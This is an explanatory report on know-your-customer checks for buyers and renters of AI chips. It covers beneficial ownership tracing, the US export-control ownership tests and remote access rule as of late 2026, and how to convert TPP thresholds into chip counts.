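# Know-your-customer checks on buyers of AI computing power: tracing ownership, connections and purchasing patterns

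## Why compute providers are asked to identify their buyers

In know-your-customer (KYC) checks on buyers of AI computing power, a company that sells or rents out AI chips establishes who its customer is, who owns and controls that customer, and whether it may lawfully supply them. The name and most of the method come from banking, where KYC means identifying a customer, verifying the identity and judging the risk, both before the relationship begins and while it lasts. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the specialised chips on which developers train and run large AI models. A Chinese firm that cannot buy the chips in its own name might still get them through a foreign subsidiary or a front company, or might rent time on chips in another country's data centre. The seller is usually the first party able to notice this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security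 (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, expects sellers to look into their customers.

### From the chip designer to the final user

A compute provider is a company that sells AI chips or servers, or rents out access to them from a data centre. Renting out access is called "infrastructure as a service". The US Commerce Department's draft definition, as given in Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), covers any service that supplies processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. A chatbot subscription does not fit this definition because the vendor has already chosen the software.

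Most AI chips pass through several companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces the routes for Nvidia, the leading designer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build the chips into servers, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, or go through the wholesale trade. A few large distributors, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, dominate that trade. They seldom deal with end customers and work through resellers, which are smaller firms around the world. The company that receives the servers may use them itself, or it may run a data centre and rent them to tenants, who may sublet them.

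| Link in the chain | Information it normally has | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer or server maker | Name, order and delivery address of its direct customer | The destination of chips that a distributor or reseller sells on |
| Distributor | The reseller's identity and orders | The reseller's own customers, unless the reseller names them |
| Hardware reseller | The end customer's name, contract and shipping address | Events after delivery |
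| Data centre or cloud firm | The tenant's billing details and log-in locations, the chips it rents and for how long | The tenant's code and data, and the customers of a tenant that sublets |

Legal responsibility weakens as chips pass through resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips. Under BIS guidance, however, a seller must inquire further when a circumstance raises a red flag, and may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. Foreign resellers are also liable, because US export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. But without cooperation from those resellers' governments, US officials may have no practical way to get their records, which makes enforcement hardest in the part of the supply chain with the most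 firms.

### KYC as banks practise it

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) models its scheme on the checks that banks make. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act and its later amendments, a bank must identify each new customer and, if the customer is a company, identify its owners and verify their identities. The bank then assesses each customer's risk and applies "enhanced due diligence" to those with higher ratings, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. After the account is opened, the bank keeps monitoring it and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A bakery with steady takings will therefore get much less scrutiny than a trading company owned through two offshore firms, but the bakery's rating should change if it starts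 wiring large sums abroad.

The record in banking is mixed. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting duties, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $40.7 billion in the United States alone in 2022.

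### Who stands behind a corporate buyer

A company's name and address say little about who controls it. In this invented example, Buyer Ltd orders a shipment of AI servers:

```
Ms Ortiz (lives in country X)
   |
   |  80% of the shares, registered in the name of Mr Hale
   v
Group Ltd (headquarters in country X)
   |
   |  100%
   v
Holding Ltd (country Y)
   |
   |  100%
   v
Buyer Ltd (country Z)
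```

A company's legal owner is whoever appears on its share register. Holding Ltd is the legal owner of Buyer Ltd, and Mr Hale is the legal owner of most of Group Ltd. Holding Ltd is also Buyer Ltd's parent, the company directly above it that owns or controls it. Group Ltd is the ultimate parent company, the one at the top of the corporate chain, with only people above it. Mr Hale is a nominee because he holds shares in his own name on behalf of someone else. A nominee can also hold a directorship in this way. Ms Ortiz is the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the register.

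Under the FinCEN definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is any individual who exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it, directly or indirectly. A company can have several beneficial owners.

A seller who looks up only Buyer Ltd's shareholders finds a firm in country Y and may stop there. The ultimate parent and the beneficial owner can also be in different countries. If Group Ltd moved its headquarters to country Y, the ultimate parent would be in Y, but the beneficial owner, Ms Ortiz, would still be in X.

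### The 2023 proposal

Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer checks in AI when Egan and Heim, then at the Harvard Kennedy School and the Centre for the Governance of AI, turned the idea into a detailed scheme. No US rule then required cloud firms to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same one abroad. A bill before Congress would have banned such rentals to users in China. Egan and Heim thought a blanket ban would be a mistake. American cloud firms would lose market share, and the ban would give up an advantage of renting chips over selling them. A cloud firm already tracks how many hours each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any moment, while an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold. They also wanted to show the government who was building the most capable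 AI models, so that officials could engage with those developers on safety.

Egan and Heim designed the scheme mainly for cloud firms, but allowed for extending it to hardware sellers and to technology companies that train models on their own machines. It would apply only to customers whose total computing use approached the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading system.

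For those customers the list of possible checks is long. The provider would collect:

- the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, tax number, governing documents, directors and senior managers;
- for key personnel and every beneficial owner, the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identity number;
- an outline of what the computing power is for, with details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it.

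The provider would check customers' answers against government registries, watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose, keep records of approvals and refusals, and report "high-risk" customers to the government. Suggested signs of high risk include being on a US restricted-party list, having directors with current posts at research institutions in a country of concern, having unclear funding sources, and requesting far more computing power than the leading models need.

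Egan and Heim expected these checks to affect very few customers. Only a handful of models had reached the threshold they had in mind, and training one cost tens of millions of dollars; they cite an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4. Orders that large go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. They also predicted that most users would be far below the threshold and a few far above it, with hardly anyone in between.

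That reasoning is sound for training the largest models through the cloud, but not for much beyond that. Egan and Heim expected the number of affected developers to grow, since the computing power used in training was doubling every six to twelve months, and they left out the power needed to run trained models. They also conceded that a buyer in China could gather individually exported chips into a larger cluster. A hardware reseller therefore cannot assume that a small order is harmless, as a cloud firm can with a small tenant.

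They also foresaw that a customer could evade the checks by splitting a large project among several providers, much as depositors split their cash, or by hiding behind shell companies. Providers could detect the splitting by sharing information, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists as a limit of KYC that a customer turned down by one provider can spread its work across other providers or jurisdictions.

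### Cloud firms as intermediaries

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for cloud firms. Governments depend heavily on what AI developers report about themselves. The paper argues that the companies that rent out the chips could check those reports, much as airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding under government rules. A provider could help protect its customers' models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify who they are and what kind of work they run, and cut off those who break the rules.

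How thoroughly a provider could check its customers depends on what data it can see. Heim and colleagues found from privacy policies and interviews with providers that cloud firms already collect names, bank details and internet addresses, the type of chips each customer rents and for how long, and technical readings such as power use and network traffic. By design, the firms normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data. The technical readings may still show whether a large customer is training a model or running a finished one. In one laboratory study, software sorted AI workloads by type with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the test conditions were more controlled than those in a working data centre, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if false alarms go to a regulator.

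Privacy is the standing objection to these checks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, for the view that KYC in the cloud is incompatible with other regulation, including privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that the checks would cover only a small number of companies, and that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. This argument holds for records of chip use, but is weaker for the home addresses and birth dates of directors and owners, who are individuals.

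The US government first tried to regulate cloud firms directly. Mayer Brown (2024) traces the attempt to a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity, which produced no rule, and a second order in October 2023, which added reports on foreign users who train large AI models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on that basis in January 2024. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still lists it as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025.

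Customer checks did become law through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that position and requires data centres and chip exporters to look into who owns or controls their customers. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have restricted only firms on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The new rule goes further in one respect, covering large-scale supply to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under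 a US arms embargo.

### Two purposes, two kinds of information

The 2024 proposal, as Baker Botts summarised it, combined identification of foreign customers with disclosure of large training runs. Identification is meant to enforce export controls, and disclosure is meant to give governments information about the development of the most capable AI models.

Export controls depend largely on who the buyer is. The seller needs to know where the buyer is headquartered, which company is its ultimate parent, and whether either is on a restricted list. Avellar and Grunewald separate this from checking where the chips are and how they are being used. They regard KYC as a screen before export that cannot serve as ongoing surveillance afterwards.

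To monitor frontier AI development, officials mainly need to know how much computing power a customer is using and whether it is training a model. Ownership matters chiefly because officials need to know whom to contact. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) takes this use of KYC furthest, including it among eleven mechanisms for halting training above a set size anywhere in the world.

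An American AI company that rents fifty thousand chips in Texas for its own use raises little export-control concern, but it is the kind of customer that the second purpose, surveying frontier training, is meant to cover. A trading firm in Southeast Asia that orders eight servers would not appear in such a survey, but under the rules as of November 2026, the seller needs a licence to supply it with advanced chips if the firm's ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing.

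Heim and colleagues judge that customers can potentially spoof much of the identity data that providers collect, but that the billing records of chips and hours are very hard or impossible to alter. A cloud firm can therefore use its billing records to work out fairly reliably how much computing power a customer has used, but it needs evidence from outside the relationship to establish who the customer is. Heim and colleagues think that if a well-funded buyer is actively hiding its identity, this may take inquiries as deep as those banks make into their riskiest clients.

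## Which ownership tests the law applies

US export law applies several ownership tests to buyers of AI chips, and a buyer can pass one and fail another. As of December 2026, the main test is where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A newer rule extends that test to companies that rent the chips after delivery. A third rule, which BIS has suspended until January 2027, depends on whether firms on the Entity List own at least half of the buyer. A compute provider needs to know which test it is applying before tracing shareholders.

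These tests are all part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, including a change of use. The foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips. A server maker in Taiwan may therefore have to apply these tests even if neither it nor its customer is American.

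| Test | Who must apply it | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and ultimate-parent test | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips | The chips are for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau | In force since 17 November 2023; reaffirmed 31 May 2026 |
| Remote access rule | The same parties, and owners and operators of data centres abroad | "Knowledge" that a data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to or for such companies | In force since 19 November 2026; existing services have 90 days to obtain a licence |
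| Licence for five added countries | Anyone who ships advanced chips to or within them | Destination in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US-headquartered group and the shipper reports the transaction | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Conditions for chip sales to China | Exporters seeking a licence for chips of the Nvidia H200 class or below | An application for case-by-case review of an export from the United States to China or Macau | In force since 15 January 2026 |
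| Affiliates Rule | Anyone dealing in goods under the EAR | Listed parties together own at least 50 percent of a firm | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| 2024 proposal on cloud customers | US cloud providers | A foreign customer opens an account | Never made final |

### The headquarters of the ultimate parent

The October 2022 controls depended mainly on where the chips were going, so companies could still get them through foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap with a test based on headquarters, in force from 17 November 2023. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is located.

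In the previous section's invented ownership chain, Buyer Ltd is at the bottom and Group Ltd is at the top. If Group Ltd has its headquarters in China, a sale to Buyer Ltd needs a licence, wherever Buyer Ltd and the holding company in between are located. The nationality and home of the beneficial owner, Ms Ortiz, are also irrelevant to this test. If she lived in Shenzhen and Group Ltd really had its headquarters in Tokyo, the test as worded would not cover the sale.

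For about a year, exporters had reason to doubt whether the test still applied. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, moved the test for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations and made it part of a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. An exporter could read this as suspending the older test too, since it was now in the same paragraph.

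The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the headquarters test predates the AI Diffusion Rule and still applies. The policy of non-enforcement covered only chips for other buyers. The guidance does not define headquarters or specify what percentage of ownership makes a shareholder a parent, so sellers have to judge both.

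Trump administration officials disagree about whether there was a gap in the meantime, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The article also suggests that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months. That figure looks too high, because the guidance came less than 17 months after the AI Diffusion Rule and only about a year after the non-enforcement announcement.

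The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also appears to have considered the test in force before the guidance. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) expressly kept a "presumption of denial" for buyers outside China whose parent has its headquarters there, meaning that BIS will normally refuse the licence. BIS probably would not have kept this policy if it thought those buyers needed no licence. But this shows only how BIS understood the law, not that exporters were applying for licences or that anyone was stopping shipments.

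The guidance was more lenient towards companies that already had the chips. "Bona fide" data centre operators that otherwise complied with the regulations could keep using and servicing them "until further notice". Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes this as a limited, temporary reprieve. The law firm also notes that BIS directed readers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which may mean that BIS expects exporters to review past sales.

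### BIS's earlier position on renting

The headquarters test applied to chips, but under BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, renting out computing power was not an export. As Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains, an export takes place when hardware or software leaves the country or when someone makes software available for download abroad, and a customer who logs in to a distant server receives neither hardware nor software.

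BIS treated hosted software similarly. A company that let foreign users run a program on its American server did not count as exporting it if they could not download the program and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. In Wiley's view, this meant that US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence.

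In May 2025 BIS warned that a licence could be necessary when a supplier knew that a data centre would train AI models for a Chinese customer's weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence work. Because the warning depended on the purpose of the work, it did not cover an ordinary Chinese technology company renting chips in Malaysia to train a commercial model.

### The remote access rule

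The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely keeps the old definition of an export, and BIS still does not treat each log-in as one. It regulates the supply of the chips according to who will use them remotely. Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large volume of computing power to or for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau.

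The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts.

A large volume means chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, which is more than 570 chips of the H200 class. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Two sites in different cities could therefore count as one. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau. It also says the industry should comment on the threshold and on how TPP is added up.

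The rule continues to apply after the sale. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for Malaysian customers and two years later begins renting a large share of them to a company from Shanghai, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original purchase. Suppliers also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not take them outside the rule.

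Indirect access counts as well. If a Singapore reseller rents the capacity and passes it on to the Shanghai company, the data centre is still supplying a company from a D:5 country. Checking who owns the reseller would not reveal this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in" D:5 countries or Macau. This duty is broader than the licence test, which concerns companies and where they are headquartered. It also covers minority stakes and, because the word used is "persons", individuals.

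A cloud customer headquartered in Tokyo might have a Shanghai investor that holds 15 percent of its shares. That stake alone would not require a licence, but the provider is still expected to know about it because the investor may have other means of control, such as the right to appoint most of the board. BIS presents this due diligence as part of complying with the new control, and a provider that never looked for such an investor would find it hard to argue later that it lacked knowledge.

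BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception will be hard to check without seeing the customer's code, because the same chips can run a recommender one week and train a language model the next. A provider relying on the exception will need at least a clear statement from the customer and a way to notice changes in how the chips are used.

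Applications under the rule get case-by-case review. A Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary therefore faces a presumption of denial if it applies to buy the chips, but its landlord can apply to rent it the same capacity without that presumption. BIS may give more weight to a landlord's ability to cut off a tenant, an argument Egan and Heim made in 2023, but the review standard alone does not show how many licences BIS will grant.

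Data centres that were already providing such services when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day provision protects some shipments already on their way, subject to conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". It is an interim final rule, so it applies during the comment period, which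 ends on 19 January 2027. A search of its text for "artificial intelligence" will find little, because an executive order has replaced the term with "super intelligence", or SI.

### The dispute over past deployments

The rule also contains statements about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". An operator whose earlier services were lawful needs a licence only to continue them, but if the chips had needed a licence from the start, the operator and its suppliers could face penalties for what they have already done.

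Operators can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, which they were entitled to rely on when planning. They can also note that the Bureau of Industry and Security itself refers to "new restrictions" in its summary and calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" in its explanation. An extension would have been unnecessary if the existing controls already covered the same activity. The 90-day period also suggests that the restrictions were new, since a regulator does not usually give companies three months to seek permission for something it regards as plainly illegal.

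The government's best argument probably rests on the wording of the older headquarters test, which covers chips "for" a company from a D:5 country. That may be broader than chips sold to one. If a data centre ordered its servers to a single Chinese tenant's specifications, with that tenant's money, BIS could say that the chips were for the tenant. The opinion that renting is not an export would then be irrelevant, because the violation would be the original shipment. The May 2026 guidance also left room for this argument, because it exempted only bona fide operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the regulations, and only for the time being.

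Based on these texts, the operators' case looks strong for a data centre that served many customers, some of them Chinese, and much weaker for one built around a single Chinese tenant. Many real projects may fall between the two, and for these the contracts, the source of the money and the date the tenant signed would matter a great deal.

An operator that applies for a licence will tell BIS which Chinese companies its data centre has been serving, and BIS could use that information to look into the earlier shipments. If it doesn't apply, it would have to stop serving those companies or risk being cut off from future chips. Operators in this position have good reason to get legal advice well before February.

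### Five countries and the exception for American groups

The November rule also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule restored earlier licence requirements for two more groups of countries, D:1 and D:4, which BIS uses for national-security and missile-technology concerns.

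In the five countries, a recipient needs no licence if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. A Seattle company's data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, but a Japanese company's data centre there cannot. Orders from both will show a Malaysian name and address, so the seller has to trace ownership to the ultimate parent before it ships without a licence. The seller should require as much proof that a buyer has an American parent as it would that a buyer has no Chinese parent.

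The exclusion comes with a reporting duty. Stan describes monthly reports filed by the American companies, while Morrison Foerster places the duty on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. It is safer for a seller to follow the law firm's version. The remote access rule still applies to American-owned companies, so the Seattle company needs a licence if its data centre starts renting more than 12 million TPP to companies from China.

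Under a related test, chip factories and packaging companies that handle certain advanced chips must presume that the chips are for data centres and need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. The November rule reduced the ways they can do so, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is based. The aim is to stop a company from getting around the limits on buying AI chips by having its own made in a third country.

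### Conditions for selling chips to China

On 15 January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China itself of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The November rule's summary lists four main changes, none of them to these conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the American exporter to collect information about the Chinese recipient, known as the consignee, and about that recipient's own customers:

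- The exporter must submit a description of the recipient's KYC procedures. These have to prevent remote access by military users, weapons programmes, parties on the Entity List and certain parties under US sanctions.
- It must list the intended remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, along with those elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.
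- If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither it nor its tenants will pass models trained on them to anyone whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS has given permission.
- It must also describe the physical security at the site.

The exporter relies on the recipient to carry out KYC checks. It certifies what the recipient will do, but unlike the recipient, it usually cannot see who logs in. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of the certification by any method it considers appropriate. Until it does, much depends on the honesty and competence of the recipient, which the exporter may know only from its paperwork.

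The other conditions concern supply and the chips themselves. A product's exports to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, and may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory must also pass an ownership test, which requires that it have its headquarters in the United States, not be controlled by a company from a D:5 country or Macau, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale.

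The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A distributor in Singapore that wants to send the same chips on to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, and so does a Chinese group that wants them for a subsidiary in Malaysia. The group may have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia, so a seller cannot assume that chips available to the parent are also available to the rest of the group.

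### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List identifies companies by name, so a listed company's subsidiary may not be on it, and a listed company can set up a new subsidiary faster than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add it. The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 was meant to solve this problem. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule automatically applies Entity List restrictions to a firm if one or more listed parties own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. The restrictions also apply to the firms that it owns in turn.

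Two invented buyers in Japan show how the Affiliates Rule differs from the headquarters test. The first is a wholly owned subsidiary of a Shanghai company that is not on the Entity List. It needs a licence for advanced chips because of its parent's headquarters, and the Affiliates Rule would add no further restriction. The second belongs to a company that is on the Entity List but has its headquarters in a country outside D:5. The headquarters test does not cover this buyer, and its owner's listing does not affect it while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. If the rule returns, the Entity List restrictions will immediately apply to the second buyer, even if its name, owners and business have not changed.

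The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after publishing it, and set it to return automatically a year later. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed that return by two months. The notice describes the suspension as running both "through" and "until" 10 January 2027, so a careful seller would be ready by that date.

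The date depends on diplomacy as well as export policy. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as part of the trade truce between the two countries. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Beijing likewise added two months to the suspension of its own measures, including additional tariffs and export controls on 16 American entities. Another extension in January is quite possible, and providers could get only a few days' notice, as they did in November.

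BIS expected the one-year suspension to avoid only 245 licence applications. Most of the work the rule creates is probably tracing the owners of buyers who turn out not to need a licence. A provider that has already recorded its customers' shareholders, rather than only checking customers' names against the list, can apply the rule on the day it returns instead of having to start tracing owners then.

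### Proposals in the United States

The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers has not become a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind its provisions on large training runs. He did not revoke the 2021 order behind its requirement to identify customers, so the Commerce Department could still return to that requirement.

The November rule fills only part of the gap. It applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers abroad, and BIS describes its purpose in terms of foreign data centres. Chips in a Texas data centre that have never left the United States appear to be outside it, even if the tenant is a Chinese company. The 2024 proposal would have revealed those rentals.

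The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would give BIS clear authority to control remote access to a restricted item, which it now has to do through the shipment of the chips. Wiley's account of the law before November 2026 makes no allowance for such a statute, which suggests that the bill had not become law by then. If it is not enacted before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

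### Rules in other countries

The EU and the UK control exports mainly by item, destination and end use. Neither the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation nor the UK's Export Control Order 2008 was designed to test where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and neither required cloud firms to run the kind of customer checks in the 2024 US proposal.

Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. This helps catch chips leaving the country, but not a foreign tenant who rents them inside it. In Singapore, a minister told parliament in February 2025 that the country was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would enforce those agreed multilaterally.

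A data centre in either country can therefore comply with local law and still violate American law. To give both governments a reason to help, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

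## Deciding which buyers to check and what to ask them

Tracing a company to its ultimate parent can take an analyst several hours, and a large cloud firm has far more accounts than analysts. If a provider with 100,000 business customers spent four hours on each, it would need more than 200 people working full time for a year. If it checked only the 2,000 customers that matter most, it would need five. But it has to choose those customers before investigating any of them, using only what an order or a sign-up form shows: the size of the order, the product, the place of delivery and the type of customer.

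### Sorting buyers

A hardware seller needs to check every buyer of advanced chips against the Entity List and get a statement of its ultimate parent, whatever the size of the order. The headquarters test has no minimum quantity. Dealing with a listed firm without a licence is a violation even if the seller didn't know about the listing, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Size matters much more for rentals, because the remote access rule applies only above 12 million TPP.

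Sellers can skip detailed checks on many customers because of what they are buying. A firm that rents ordinary processors for its website needs little more than a name check. Even a small order may need early attention if it is going to Malaysia or one of the other four added countries, because the shipment needs either a licence or good evidence of an American parent. The type of customer also matters, since a listed manufacturer with audited accounts is easier to assess than a new trading company. According to Morgan Lewis's summary, BIS's May 2025 guidance recommends extra checks on new customers, firms that rent out computing power, and data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers.

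A provider could turn this into three levels of checking. The TPP figures below are illustrative and no law sets them:

- **Every account:** legal name, country, payment details and an automated check against restricted-party lists.
- **Every buyer of advanced chips, and every tenant renting more than 1 million TPP:** a declared headquarters and ultimate parent, with a corporate chart.
- **Resellers, hardware buyers in the five added countries, tenants above 3 million TPP, and anyone whose answer about its parent is incomplete:** the full questionnaire, with documents.

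The 3 million TPP cutoff for the full questionnaire is a quarter of the legal threshold. A group that wanted more than 12 million TPP without answering it would need at least five accounts, and would have to give false or incomplete information about the parent company for most of them. A lower cutoff would force the group to open more accounts, but would also require more legitimate customers to answer the questionnaire.

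### Converting 12 million TPP into chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP in a technical note to 3A090, the entry for AI chips on its control list. The formula is:

```
TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
```

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These operations make up most of the computation in running a neural network. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. A provider can therefore take the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations a second, and multiply it by the length in bits of the numbers involved. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation uses the ordinary, "dense" speed. Datasheets often lead with a "sparse" speed, which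 assumes that many of the numbers are zero and is usually twice as high.

Nvidia lists the H100's dense speed at 16 bits as about 989 trillion operations a second. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so a total TPP of 12,000,000 takes about 760 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). The table gives the same calculation for other chips, using the makers' published speeds and assuming four eight-chip servers to a rack.

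| Chip | Dense speed, trillion operations a second | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,800 | About 760 | 95 servers, or 24 racks |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 at 16 bits | 20,900 | About 575 | 72 servers, or 18 racks |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers, or 11 racks |
| Nvidia B300, in GB300 racks of 72 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks |

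The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing speed. The lower figure for the H200 class, about 570 chips, is for a chip at the top of that class, and the MI325X is almost at that level.

Three racks fit in a small room and draw roughly 0.4 megawatts, while 95 H100 servers draw about 1 megawatt before cooling. BIS recommends extra scrutiny at 10 megawatts, so a provider that examined only sites that large would miss many smaller ones that can exceed the computing threshold.

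TPP measures speed, but cloud firms usually bill by the hour. A tenant with 700 H200s for a year gets far more computing than one with 800 for a day, but only the second has access to more than 12 million TPP. The provider therefore has to record the largest number of chips each customer can use at once, as well as the hours it bills.

### Adding up sites and accounts

Linked data centres count as one towards the threshold. Suppose an operator has sites in Johor, Batam and Bangkok that rent 5 million, 4 million and 4 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. If the sites work independently, each is well below the threshold. If all three are linked, the total is 13 million and the operator needs a licence. If only Johor and Batam are linked, they count as 9 million, Bangkok counts separately as 4 million, and the operator doesn't need a licence. A list of addresses doesn't show which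 sites are linked, so the compliance department has to ask the engineers whether the sites share storage and whether one system assigns jobs to all of them.

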